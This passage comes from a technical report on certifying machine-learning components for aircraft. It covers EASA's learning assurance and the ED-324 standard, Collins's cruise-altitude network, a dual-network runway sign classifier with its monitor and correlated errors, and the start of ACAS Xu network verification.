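| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not yet | Draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 |

The status of the proposed rules comes from *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The draft standard is running late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, gave a target of June 2026, when the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. The current target comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page, which also lists a meeting on 7 December 2026 and schedules the supporting information and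 use cases for June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main worry about the standard was whether it would arrive in time to support the agency's own rules.

### A process shaped like a W

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the item and the system. For a learned component, EASA and the committee draw a W, which is two Vs in a row. In the first V, engineers design, train and check the model. In the second, they turn it into software or hardware for the aircraft and check the result.

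This process is meant to provide what EASA calls learning assurance. Developers must show with adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalises and withstands disturbances well enough. The definition closely follows that of development assurance but refers to errors in learning. It does not require anyone to understand the trained network.

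For the network that estimates altitude from a camera image, the main steps would be as follows, with EASA's objective numbers in brackets:

1. Engineers write the component's requirements (DA-02). These include the 20-foot accuracy limit and the detection of images unlike those that the component should handle.
2. They define each parameter of the operational design domain (DA-03) and state what the data must be like (DA-04), including its origin, accuracy, labelling and completeness. They then validate all these requirements (DA-07).
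3. They collect and label images, check them against the data requirements (DM-07 and DM-08), and divide them into three independent sets. One set is for adjusting the weights, one for comparing versions of the model, and one for the final test.
4. They choose measures of performance, train the network and evaluate it (LM-02 and LM-05). They also state how well its performance should carry over to new images (LM-04).
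5. They verify the trained model against its requirements, which ends the first V.
6. They convert the model into a form that can run on the aircraft, show that the conversion has not degraded it (LM-06), and verify it again as part of the system.

The component's domain can be narrower than the system's. Suppose the aircraft operates in visibility down to one kilometre, but the network meets its accuracy requirement only down to three. Engineers can set the component's visibility limit at three kilometres, but the system must then detect when visibility falls below that and get the altitude from another source.

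EASA relies on specialists to judge whether the list of parameters is complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* finds that the agency gives only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about the whole system's operation into a domain for the component, or how to trace between the two.

Training may also reveal a need that no higher requirement covers, such as a minimum camera exposure. EASA calls the resulting requirement "derived". Engineers must pass it to the system's safety assessment (DA-08), validate it, and work out how it affects safety and the system's other requirements (DA-09). A requirement that can't be traced to a higher one therefore gets a safety review, as in conventional development, but only if someone has written it down.

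### What takes the place of traceability and coverage

EASA does not match its objectives one by one to those of DO-178C, but a rough comparison is possible.

| Evidence for ordinary software | Nearest equivalent for a learned component | EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Links from higher to lower requirements | Links from the system's operating conditions to the component's domain, plus requirements for the data | DA-03, DA-04 |
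| Review of the lower requirements | Checks that the data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled | DM-07, DM-08 |
| Tests of each requirement | Measured performance on independent data | LM-02, LM-05 |
| Structural coverage | Limits on the error to expect on new inputs | LM-04 |

The first row preserves only part of what traceability does. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe records that trace each version of the model back through its training runs and data preparation to the raw data. If the altitude network makes errors over snow, engineers could use these records to find a batch of mislabelled winter images. The records show how the network was produced but, unlike conventional trace links, they don't show what each part is for.

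Proposed Issue 03 apparently goes further. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA now describes the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers would show that an output arose within the declared conditions instead of showing which requirement led to it. This is a much weaker link, because a network can still give a wrong answer within those conditions.

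Objective LM-04 asks for a bound on generalisation, meaning a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The simplest such argument uses test results. Let *p* be the unknown probability that an altitude estimate misses the 20-foot limit. The chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent test images is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, engineers can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The largest value they cannot reject is about 3/*n*. After 30,000 test images without a miss, they can say with 95% confidence that the network misses the limit on at most about one image in 10,000.

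The result is still compatible with three or four misses in every hour of flight, because a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. The calculation also assumes that the test images resemble those the aircraft will meet and that they are independent, which 30,000 consecutive frames from one approach would not be.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, for example of the model's complexity. EASA warns that current technology may not meet some of the agency's objectives. It describes generalisation bounds as particularly immature for unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels.

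Two further properties are stability and robustness. A stable model's output does not change sharply when the input changes slightly, so a little camera noise should not move the altitude estimate by 50 feet. A robust model also copes with adverse conditions, such as glare or a dirty lens. Evidence of stability can extend a test result from one image to a small neighbourhood of similar images. But these neighbourhoods may cover only a tiny fraction of the domain, and the test results may not hold in the gaps between them.

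These objectives replace coverage analysis better as a way to find weak tests than as a way to find unrequested behaviour. A gap in code coverage is in a specific part of the code, but a statistical bound only limits how often the altitude network is likely to be wrong. It doesn't show where the errors are or whether they have a common cause.

### Who needs an explanation

EASA demands explainability, which it defines as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. The information must have the right level of detail and come at the right time. The agency identifies four groups who need it: developers, certification authorities, people who use the system in operation, and those who examine its behaviour afterwards, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators.

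It divides their needs into two kinds. Pilots and air traffic controllers need "operational explainability", which should help them understand an output, anticipate what the system will do and trust it appropriately. For the altitude network, this might mean a warning that low cloud has made the estimate unreliable, but not a diagram of the network's activations, which would distract them.

The other three groups need "development and post-operational explainability". EASA wants it to help them establish causal relationships between inputs and outputs, find the model's limits, detect bias, and identify and explain poor performance in parts of the input space. The agency says these groups are interested in a very detailed view of the system's inner functioning. This goes well beyond a display for the pilot and, taken literally, would require much of what mechanistic interpretability aims to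 provide.

The methods that Bezzecchi and colleagues list are more modest. A developer may choose a more interpretable model, extract approximate rules from a network, or produce heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced its output. Safety analyses should also document how outputs relate to inputs. A heat map could help an engineer discover that a mark on the lens was influencing the altitude network's output, but a sensible-looking map for one image does not guarantee a sensible one for the next. Methods for getting direct evidence of what a network represents internally are still mostly at the research stage.

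EASA hopes that learning assurance will open the black box "as much as practicable", but it accepts that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" and that applicants may then have to address the remaining risk by other means. A separate part of its framework covers such cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise expect additional safety measures when full insight into a model's logic is unavailable. A runtime monitor is an obvious candidate, since an independent check can reject an implausible altitude whatever its cause.

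EASA therefore holds that developers should explain the model as well as they can and compensate for what they cannot explain. EASA (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, describes the right level of explanation as one that fits the safety and operational context. This is practical, but it does not specify how much additional mitigation would make up for a given lack of understanding, so an applicant and an authority could disagree about the amount without either misreading the guidance.

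The joint standard, ED-324, requires less in this area because its first issue leaves out human factors, on which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report. A developer who fully complied with ED-324 might therefore still have to meet EASA's requirements for explanations to pilots.

### Where decomposition stops

The committee dealt with the missing trace links by drawing a boundary around the part of the system that lacks them.

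The ML constituent is inside the boundary. SAE International and EUROCAE define it as one or more models, with the data processing needed to run them, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". It can take two forms.

In the first form, the constituent contains several items. The altitude network's constituent might contain a software item that corrects the camera image, a chip that runs the network, and another software item that converts the result to feet. In the second form, the constituent is only part of an item. A large navigation program might use a small network to correct one sensor reading. The constituent would then consist of the network and the few lines of code that prepare its input and output, and engineers would develop the rest of the program in the ordinary way.

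EASA's Issue 02 describes only one form of constituent, a collection of hardware or software items. In mefby's account of Proposed Issue 03, an "AI constituent" can contain either a group of items or part of a single item, so the agency may be adopting both forms.

Above the constituent, engineers follow the usual system process, dividing functions among parts and tracing requirements. They write requirements for the constituent itself, and inside it they switch to a process for machine learning. They can still separate image correction from the network, but they do not try to divide the network into parts with separate purposes. They verify the trained model as a whole, using data.

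This corresponds closely to modular verification, with the constituent's performance requirements as the guarantee. But that guarantee is usually weaker than in the altitude signal example, where it held for every image. If the network may fail to meet the 20-foot limit on one image in 10,000, engineers can conclude by the same reasoning only that the signal will rarely be wrong. They then have to show that the aircraft can tolerate these errors, including several in a row, because a problem with one image may well affect the next.

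The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, but it also treats machine learning safety as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These views are compatible only if the requirement specifies how much error is acceptable. A model that gives some wrong answers can then still count as correct, so the safety argument depends largely on who sets the threshold and how the rest of the system handles the errors.

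### From the trained model to flight code

After verifying the trained model, engineers still have to put it on the aircraft. They usually train models on powerful computers with software that changes frequently, whereas avionics hardware has limited memory and processing power. The flight version may use less precise numbers or calculate in a different order, so its outputs can differ from those of the verified model.

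Even the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep many more digits, so their rounding errors are much smaller, but a network may perform millions of additions, and the errors can add up.

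ED-324 links the two Vs with an ML Model Description, an unambiguous record of all the operations in the network and how data flows between them. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) connects this record with EASA's objective IMP-04. The record contains what is needed to run the model and omits what mattered only in training, such as the learning rate.

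Engineers then apply the usual standards unchanged, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. A programmer can trace each multiplication in the code to an operation in the description. This restores traceability below the trained model, but the trace ends at the description. The link between the description and the original 20-foot requirement still depends on evidence from training and verification.

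The flight version must also behave like the trained one, a property called semantics preservation in ED-324. The related EASA objectives are SA-01 and IMP-06. Developers could repeat every verification step on the flight version or reproduce the training software's calculations exactly. Valot and colleagues write that exact reproduction would be very costly and would apply to only one version of the training software. They propose limiting the difference between the trained and flight versions instead.

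In the altitude example, let *f* be the true altitude, *f₁* the trained model's estimate and *f₂* the flight version's estimate. For any image:

|*f₂* − *f*| ≤ |*f₁* − *f*| + |*f₂* − *f₁*|

If the trained model's largest error on the test images is 17 feet, the flight version will stay within the 20-foot limit on those images as long as the two versions never differ by more than 3 feet. A limit on average bias works the same way. If engineers allow a bias of 5 feet and the trained model has a bias of 4, the two versions can differ by at most 1 foot. The engineers have to meet the strictest of these allowances.

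The method needs a formula for each measure of performance, and those formulas need checking. For mean squared error, Valot and colleagues give an allowance of ε² + 2ε|bias|, where ε is the largest difference between the outputs of the trained model and the flight version. This allowance can be too small. Suppose the trained model has errors of +10 and −10 feet on two images, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 100. If ε is 1, the formula allows an increase of 1. But the flight version's errors could be +11 and −11, which would raise the mean squared error to 121. Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error, which is 10 here, gives an allowance of 21 and covers this case.

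A tiny numerical difference can change a classifier's answer when two classes have nearly equal scores. Valot and colleagues therefore calculate how far accuracy could fall if the scores changed by ε in the worst direction.

Engineers can make ε smaller by specifying the calculation more closely. Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail, each of which includes the one before it.

| Level | What the description fixes |
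|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, using ideal numbers |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions |
| SL3 | The hardware that performs and stores each calculation, and how it rounds |

At SL3, the two versions give identical outputs. The trained model can therefore use the whole error limit, but the description depends on particular hardware and a particular compiler, the program that translates the model into machine instructions. Valot and colleagues found in tests on industrial examples that flight versions could keep the required properties with less precise numbers or on an embedded platform, so exact replication is not always necessary.

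In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) found that TVM, a widely used machine learning compiler, makes so many transformations that the translation is hard to trace. They wrote a simpler compiler for a specialised chip design, with output that can be inspected after each step, and used it to run the digit-recognition network LeNet-5 on simulators of the chip.

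Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers cannot show that the implementation is faithful by checking each item separately. They have to assess it after integration because the network's result may depend on several items working together. Even then, comparing outputs on a test set shows agreement only on that set. And if the trained network misreads altitude over snow, a faithful implementation will too.

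### Why both documents stop at level C

Issue 02 excludes any constituent that contains a level A or B item. EASA explains that it has little operational experience with its guidance and that there is no established way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It accepts only level D for unsupervised learning. Developers also may not lower the level of an item inside a constituent, even if another item backs it up.

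The first issue of ED-324 has the same ceiling for aircraft. It covers only supervised learning, in which each training example has a correct answer, and requires the model to stay fixed in service. The committee describes the ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and says that excluding learning in operation limits the risk further. Its members have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

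The match is less exact for air traffic systems on the ground, which have their own scale of software assurance levels. EASA excludes the top two levels, whereas the seventh draft of ED-324 excludes only the highest. A ground system at the second-highest level could therefore fall within the standard but outside what EASA currently accepts.

The Level C limit matters because Level C is the lowest level at which DO-178C requires the evidence that cannot be produced for a network. Learning assurance therefore has to replace some of that evidence for major failure conditions, but not yet for hazardous or catastrophic ones.

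According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned instead that the standard puts more emphasis on how developers work than on evaluating the finished component. The agency would rather see evidence of the deployed model's measurable properties, such as its expected error.

DO-178C also relies heavily on process, but its trace links and coverage results connect the process to particular lines of code. That connection is looser for a network. Two training runs on the same carefully reviewed data can start from different random weights and produce networks that disagree about an unusual image, though the records of the two runs would look almost the same. The committee can fairly reply that ED-324 also requires developers to verify the trained model and its implementation. The dispute is therefore about how much the process evidence should count, and the FAA seems right that it should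 count for less than it does with hand-written code.

Proposed Issue 03 may loosen some of EASA's limits. EASA (2026) has extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that act with little or no human involvement. According to mefby, the agency also proposes lowering the required assurance level by one step for systems shown to make operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

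EASA says it will revisit its restrictions once it has more experience, which makes the first approvals important. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected them by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, spoke of a traffic-detection system that might be certified early in 2026. But when EASA summarised its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, proposed rules and research, and no approved system. EASA may still have approved one, since the summary is not a register of approvals. Even if it has done so since 2025, it will have had little time to gain the operational experience it wants before relaxing the restrictions.

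## Two learned components assessed under existing aircraft rules

Engineers can apply to certify a learned component without waiting for the new rules. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, has agreed with the FAA on how to show that a small neural network complies with the existing regulations. In a separate study, engineers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center worked through the DO-178C objectives for a hypothetical system that reads airport signs, first at level D and then at level C.

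### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function needs only level D.

Collins deliberately chose an undemanding component. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, explained on a conference panel that the network added no new capability and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins worked with the FAA on this for more than a year.

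The function should also be unusually easy to check. Since the network imitates an existing calculation, engineers can run that calculation on any inputs and compare the two answers. They don't need anyone to label images, and only computing time limits the number of test cases. The FAA wants to study three uses of machine learning: fast substitutes for slow calculations, recognising features of an image, and perceiving the aircraft's surroundings. For the last two, there is usually no slower program that already gives the right answer.

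### What Collins and the FAA agreed

When an applicant proposes something that existing guidance does not cover, the FAA can deal with it in an issue paper, which records the problem and how the two sides will resolve it. Collins began by submitting a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared it, and the tools and settings used in training;
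- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements, including those for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, a way of using this evidence to show that equipment meets the regulations. The approved issue paper, project number SP06883WI-Q, applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network's requirements were not relaxed on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger program.

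An issue paper settles the method, but the applicant still has to produce the evidence and get the equipment approved. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude from the project that novel machine learning algorithms can pass through existing processes. Their account gives no error rates, test counts or acceptance limits, and neither they nor Evans mentions an approved product that contains the network. The case is therefore good evidence that the FAA will accept this type of argument, but we can learn little from it about how demanding the agency is.

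### The FAA's six characteristics

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine how reliably a trained model meets its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the deployed system satisfies them. The first two columns of the table follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the last column lists what an assessor would need in order to check each characteristic.

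| Characteristic | Meaning | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Outputs and data |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Outputs |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Outputs on new data |
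| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Outputs on new data |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Outputs, or the weights |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data covers all valid input values | Data and the domain's limits |

None of the six requires anyone to understand how the network works, though sensitivity comes closest. An engineer can test sensitivity from outside, for example by adding 100 kilograms to the aircraft's weight and seeing how far the suggested altitude moves, but this gives the sensitivity only at that point. A program with access to the network's weights can calculate a limit on the change over a whole range of inputs, still without anyone needing to know what any neuron represents.

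The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is narrower than the usual one, which covers any behaviour the requirements don't specify. Under the FAA's definition, a very wrong altitude inside the operational design domain counts as error, and it can barely change the average error. Suppose a network is 100 feet off in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and 20,000 feet off in the other. Its mean error is 102 feet, compared with 100 feet without the bad case. An applicant would need a separate requirement on the largest error to exclude such a case.

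Darren Cofer, the Collins engineer among Bezzecchi's co-authors, had already identified this gap in a presentation (Cofer, 2023). He dismissed both traceability and structural coverage as evidence for a learned component, but asked how a developer can show that training introduced no unintended behaviour.

Trung Pham, a technical expert at the FAA, argues in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025) that verification of an item's requirements should be independent of the development method, because those requirements come from the system whichever method the developer chooses. This approach is close to modular verification. It fits level D well but the higher levels less well, because at those levels DO-178C requires evidence about the inside of a program.

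Level D does not require structural coverage or tests of low-level requirements, so Collins did not have to find a substitute for either. The agreement does not settle what the FAA would accept in their place.

### The runway sign classifier at level D

The Munich and NASA study, *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, gives much more detail, although no authority had to approve the result. It describes three versions of a system that finds airport signs with a forward-facing camera. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot and is at level D. The second watches for signs such as "do not enter", warns the pilot and brakes if the pilot does not react, which puts it at level C. The third helps steer an autonomous aircraft on the ground and would be at level B or A. All three could use the same network.

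In their analysis of low-criticality systems, Dmitriev and colleagues base their argument for level D on treating a trained network as a model under DO-331. This supplement to DO-178C covers software that engineers develop from models such as control diagrams, and it allows a model to serve as the low-level requirements for the code. Training takes place before the software process begins, and the programmers receive a finished mathematical model to turn into code. The high-level requirements are the written requirements used to develop that model. Nobody can trace the weights to them, but level D does not require any tracing of low-level requirements.

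Dmitriev and colleagues considered and rejected classifying the weights as parameter data items, although the description seems to fit. DO-178C uses this category for tables and configuration files that change what a program does without changing its code. Even at level D, the standard requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for a small table but impossible for a large network. Whether the same weights are acceptable therefore depends on how they are labelled. The label they chose has a precedent in model-based development, but it does not make the network any easier to verify.

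They developed the sign classifier in five steps:

1. They wrote requirements for the system and the network. The network receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels and must find red mandatory signs and yellow information signs, draw a box around each, take no more than 100 milliseconds, and detect more than 95% of signs. They chose the system-level numbers arbitrarily.
2. They produced 500 labelled images of four airports with FlightGear, a flight simulator. They used 55% for training, 15% for comparing versions of the network and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from online videos of taxiing aircraft.
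3. They trained YOLOv2, a widely used object-detection network, and adjusted its training settings until it scored above 99% on the comparison images.
4. They tested it on the simulated test images, where it did worse at first. The failures came mainly from having too few training images of some conditions and from badly placed boxes in the data. They corrected these problems, repeated the tests and then moved on to the real images.
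5. Colleagues reviewed the requirements, the training images and the tests. Each group of test images sat in a folder named after a requirement, so reviewers could confirm that every requirement had a test.

The final score on the simulated and real test images together was above 99%, which is good for a demonstration but would be a weak basis for approval. The combined set had about 200 images, and even a perfect score on 200 independent images would only show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1.5%. The images were also not fully independent of development, because failures on the simulated test set had guided the corrections.

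Dmitriev and colleagues call their measure precision but define it as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present, which most researchers call recall. It does not count false alarms, so they tested separately on images without signs. It also covers only a sign's location and colour class. Ordinary character-recognition software reads the text, and they did not report how well it performed.

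DO-178C has 11 development and verification objectives at level D that they considered relevant. They dealt with them as follows:

| Treatment | Number | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing requirements and training images | 3 | High-level requirements exist, are accurate and consistent, and include any derived ones |
| Using one document for two tiers | 2 | High-level requirements comply with system requirements and trace to them |
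| Testing on a desktop computer | 2 | The code meets its high-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs |
| Reviewing the tests | 1 | Tests cover the high-level requirements |
| Leaving the objective to ordinary methods | 3 | Software architecture, loading the code, and compatibility with the aircraft's computer |

Nothing in the table required much reinterpretation of the standard. The most unusual step was counting the training images as part of the high-level requirements, which gave reviewers a reason to inspect them. The standard did not require anyone to show how those images led to the network's behaviour.

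### Two networks at level C

For the braking version, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network and a monitor that compares the two outputs. If the networks disagree, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The added network, Faster R-CNN, differs from YOLOv2 in almost every respect that the developers could control:

| | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
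|---|---|---|
| Method | Finds and classifies signs in one stage | Proposes likely locations, then classifies them |
| Main image-processing network | DarkNet-19, with 19 layers | ResNet50, with 50 layers |
| Programming language | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training images | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |
| Developers | One person or group | Different people |

The requirements also call for different hardware and for separate people to verify each network.

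This arrangement is meant to let each network stay at level D while the whole system reaches level C. Aviation practice has long allowed such reductions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that engineers assign a level based on the severity of a failure and the protection the system's architecture can provide. The monitor is simple enough to develop and certify as ordinary software.

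Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They left out others, such as those for writing and checking source code, because ordinary methods can meet them. Their treatment of the 23 falls into four groups:

| Treatment | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met by reviewing or testing | 14 | Low-level requirements exist, are accurate, and comply with high-level ones |
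| Tested on the trained model instead of the flight code | 4 | The flight code complies with low-level requirements |
| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 4 | See below |
| Left to ordinary methods | 1 | Tests cover the data and control links between components |

(Their summary says that the architecture justifies five objectives, but their detailed table gives this justification for only four.)

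Some of the 14 depend on reinterpreting the objective. The trained network counts as the low-level requirements, so those requirements exist as soon as training ends. In ordinary development, a reviewer checks whether low-level requirements comply with high-level ones by reading both. Here, the engineers checked compliance by running the network on test images. These tests are reasonable evidence, but each covers only one input, whereas a reviewer who reads a requirement considers every input it applies to.

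Four objectives rest on the architecture. A network cannot meet the first three, and it meets the last too easily for the result to mean much:

- identifying derived low-level requirements, which have no source in a higher requirement;
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones;
- showing that tests cover the low-level requirements;
- statement coverage of the code.

Dmitriev and colleagues therefore left statement coverage out of the study. They found no direct counterpart in EASA's 2023 guidance to any of the four.

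They did restore some traceability, though only for the data. Their DataTrace tool links each image to the written data requirements it satisfies, such as fog, dusk or a distance of 12 to 14 metres. Engineers can use these links to find images that satisfy no requirement and requirements with few images. But counting the images for each requirement does not show which combinations of requirements are missing. The study specifies three airports, four types of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, height and sideways offset. Four images could include all 20 of these values but would cover only four of the 1,296 possible combinations. The links also do not show which images produced a particular behaviour.

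### How much the monitor can catch

The monitor first checks that the networks gave a sign the same class. It then compares their boxes by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The monitor accepts any score of at least 0.32.

This is a loose test. Suppose each network draws a box 40 pixels wide and 15 high, but one box is 20 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 300 square pixels and together cover 900, so they score 0.33 and pass, even though one of them is off by half the width of the sign. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, rather than deriving it from the size of error that would be dangerous.

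Faster R-CNN achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images, and the average overlap between the two networks' boxes was 0.66 on the FlightGear test images. The safety argument depends on how often both networks were wrong at the same time, but neither figure measures that rate and the study does not report it.

The monitor also protects better against false warnings than against missed signs. If one network detects a sign that isn't there, the other probably won't, and the monitor will suppress the false warning. But if one network misses a real "do not enter" sign, the monitor will suppress the other's correct detection. If each network independently misses 1% of signs, the pair will fail to report about 2%, because a miss by either network is enough to suppress the warning. Designers could reduce this risk by making the system alert the pilot whenever the networks disagree, but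 that would not help when both miss the sign.

### When two networks make the same mistake

Let *p* be the probability that each network is wrong about an image. If their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is *p*². If their errors have a correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide, the probability is:

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

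The following table assumes that each network gets 1% of images wrong and that the camera takes ten images a second, the minimum in the study's requirements.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Average time between joint errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 image in 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 | 92 seconds |
| 0.5 | 1 in 198 | 20 seconds |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 seconds |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint errors about eleven times as frequent as they would be if the networks' errors were independent. In practice, joint errors would also come in bursts, because consecutive images look alike. The monitor could catch joint errors in which the networks were wrong in different ways. But this classifier has only two classes of sign, so if both networks misclassify the same sign, they must choose the same wrong class.

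Two networks' errors can be correlated even when their developers never communicate, because both networks may find the same images difficult. Suppose low sun makes 2% of images difficult, and each network gets a random half of those wrong and all other images right. Each network is then wrong on about 1% of images. Both are wrong on about a quarter of the difficult images, or 0.5% of all images, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent.

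John Knight and Nancy Leveson demonstrated this effect with ordinary software in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 130 expected if the failures had been independent. The experiment shows that engineers cannot assume that programs written by different people will fail independently. It does not show that redundancy is useless, since many failures affected only one program.

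Neural networks show the same tendency. In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann compared the errors of image classifiers and found that networks with different structures failed on the same images far more often than chance would explain. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to mislead one network often misled others, including networks trained on separate data. Neither group studied airport signs, so their results do not give a correlation for this system, but they make a correlation of zero implausible.

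Separate training data probably helps, and using two simulators was one of the better features of the sign study. If FlightGear draws shadows wrongly, X-Plane may not. But both datasets had to satisfy the same data requirements, so anything the requirements omit can be missing from both. The requirements list dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, but not night. They cover distances from 10 to 16 metres, although the system requirements carried over from the level D study call for recognising signs up to 75 metres away. Two networks trained to this specification could both fail on a distant sign at night without the monitor detecting a problem.

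### How far the existing rules reach

The two cases suggest that existing rules can accommodate a learned component at level D with little difficulty, mainly because the rules require so little of the internals of any level D program. An engineer can treat the network as a single module, write requirements for it and test it against them. The effort then goes into designing good tests, for which Collins had the advantage of an existing algorithm and the sign study had a few hundred images.

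The study satisfied the standard at level C only by adding a second network, and it is doubtful that an authority would accept this. If both networks belonged to one ML constituent, EASA's ban on lowering the level of a backed-up item would rule out the argument for the sign classifier. Dmitriev and colleagues leave the autonomous version, at level B or A, to future work.

The FAA builds general policy from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap scheduled the first position papers for early 2026. These would turn the lessons of several issue papers into stable policy for particular uses. The roadmap gave no date for formal advisory circulars or for a proposed industry standard on validating networks as black boxes. The agency thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical networks might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning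 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Engineers could strengthen the level C argument without understanding either network by measuring how often both are wrong about the same image. As with the altitude network, supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent images, in this case with no joint errors. If the FlightGear test set still contained the original 150 images, finding no joint errors in it would rule out only joint error rates above about 2%, which is higher than the rate assumed for each network alone in the table above.

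## A collision-avoidance network checked against its specification

Engineers could only test the runway sign classifier on sample images, because nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible image. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, designers had already calculated a large table that comes close to a complete list of answers. Researchers trained neural networks only to reproduce that table in less memory. If the table is right, a network can be wrong only where it differs from the table, and engineers can search for every such difference.

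### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system that large airliners carry today. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

A computer calculated the rules for choosing between these advisories. The designers described how aircraft move and how undesirable each outcome would be, and from that the computer calculated a score for every advisory in every situation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the size of the raw scores at hundreds of gigabytes. A version reduced by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half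 a gigabyte of memory.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined a prototype that replaces the table with 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder;
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading;
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's;
- the aircraft's speed;
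- the intruder's speed.

The system uses two further variables to choose a network: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine possible values, and the previous advisory, which has five. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and produces a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Designers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which also produce outputs for all the situations between the tested ones.

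### Proving a property for every input

Once we know which ReLU neurons are active (passing on their sums) and which are inactive (passing on zero), the network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether a set of linear equations and limits has a solution.

A verifier searches for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfies the network's equations, keeps the inputs within their permitted range and violates the property that engineers want to prove. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

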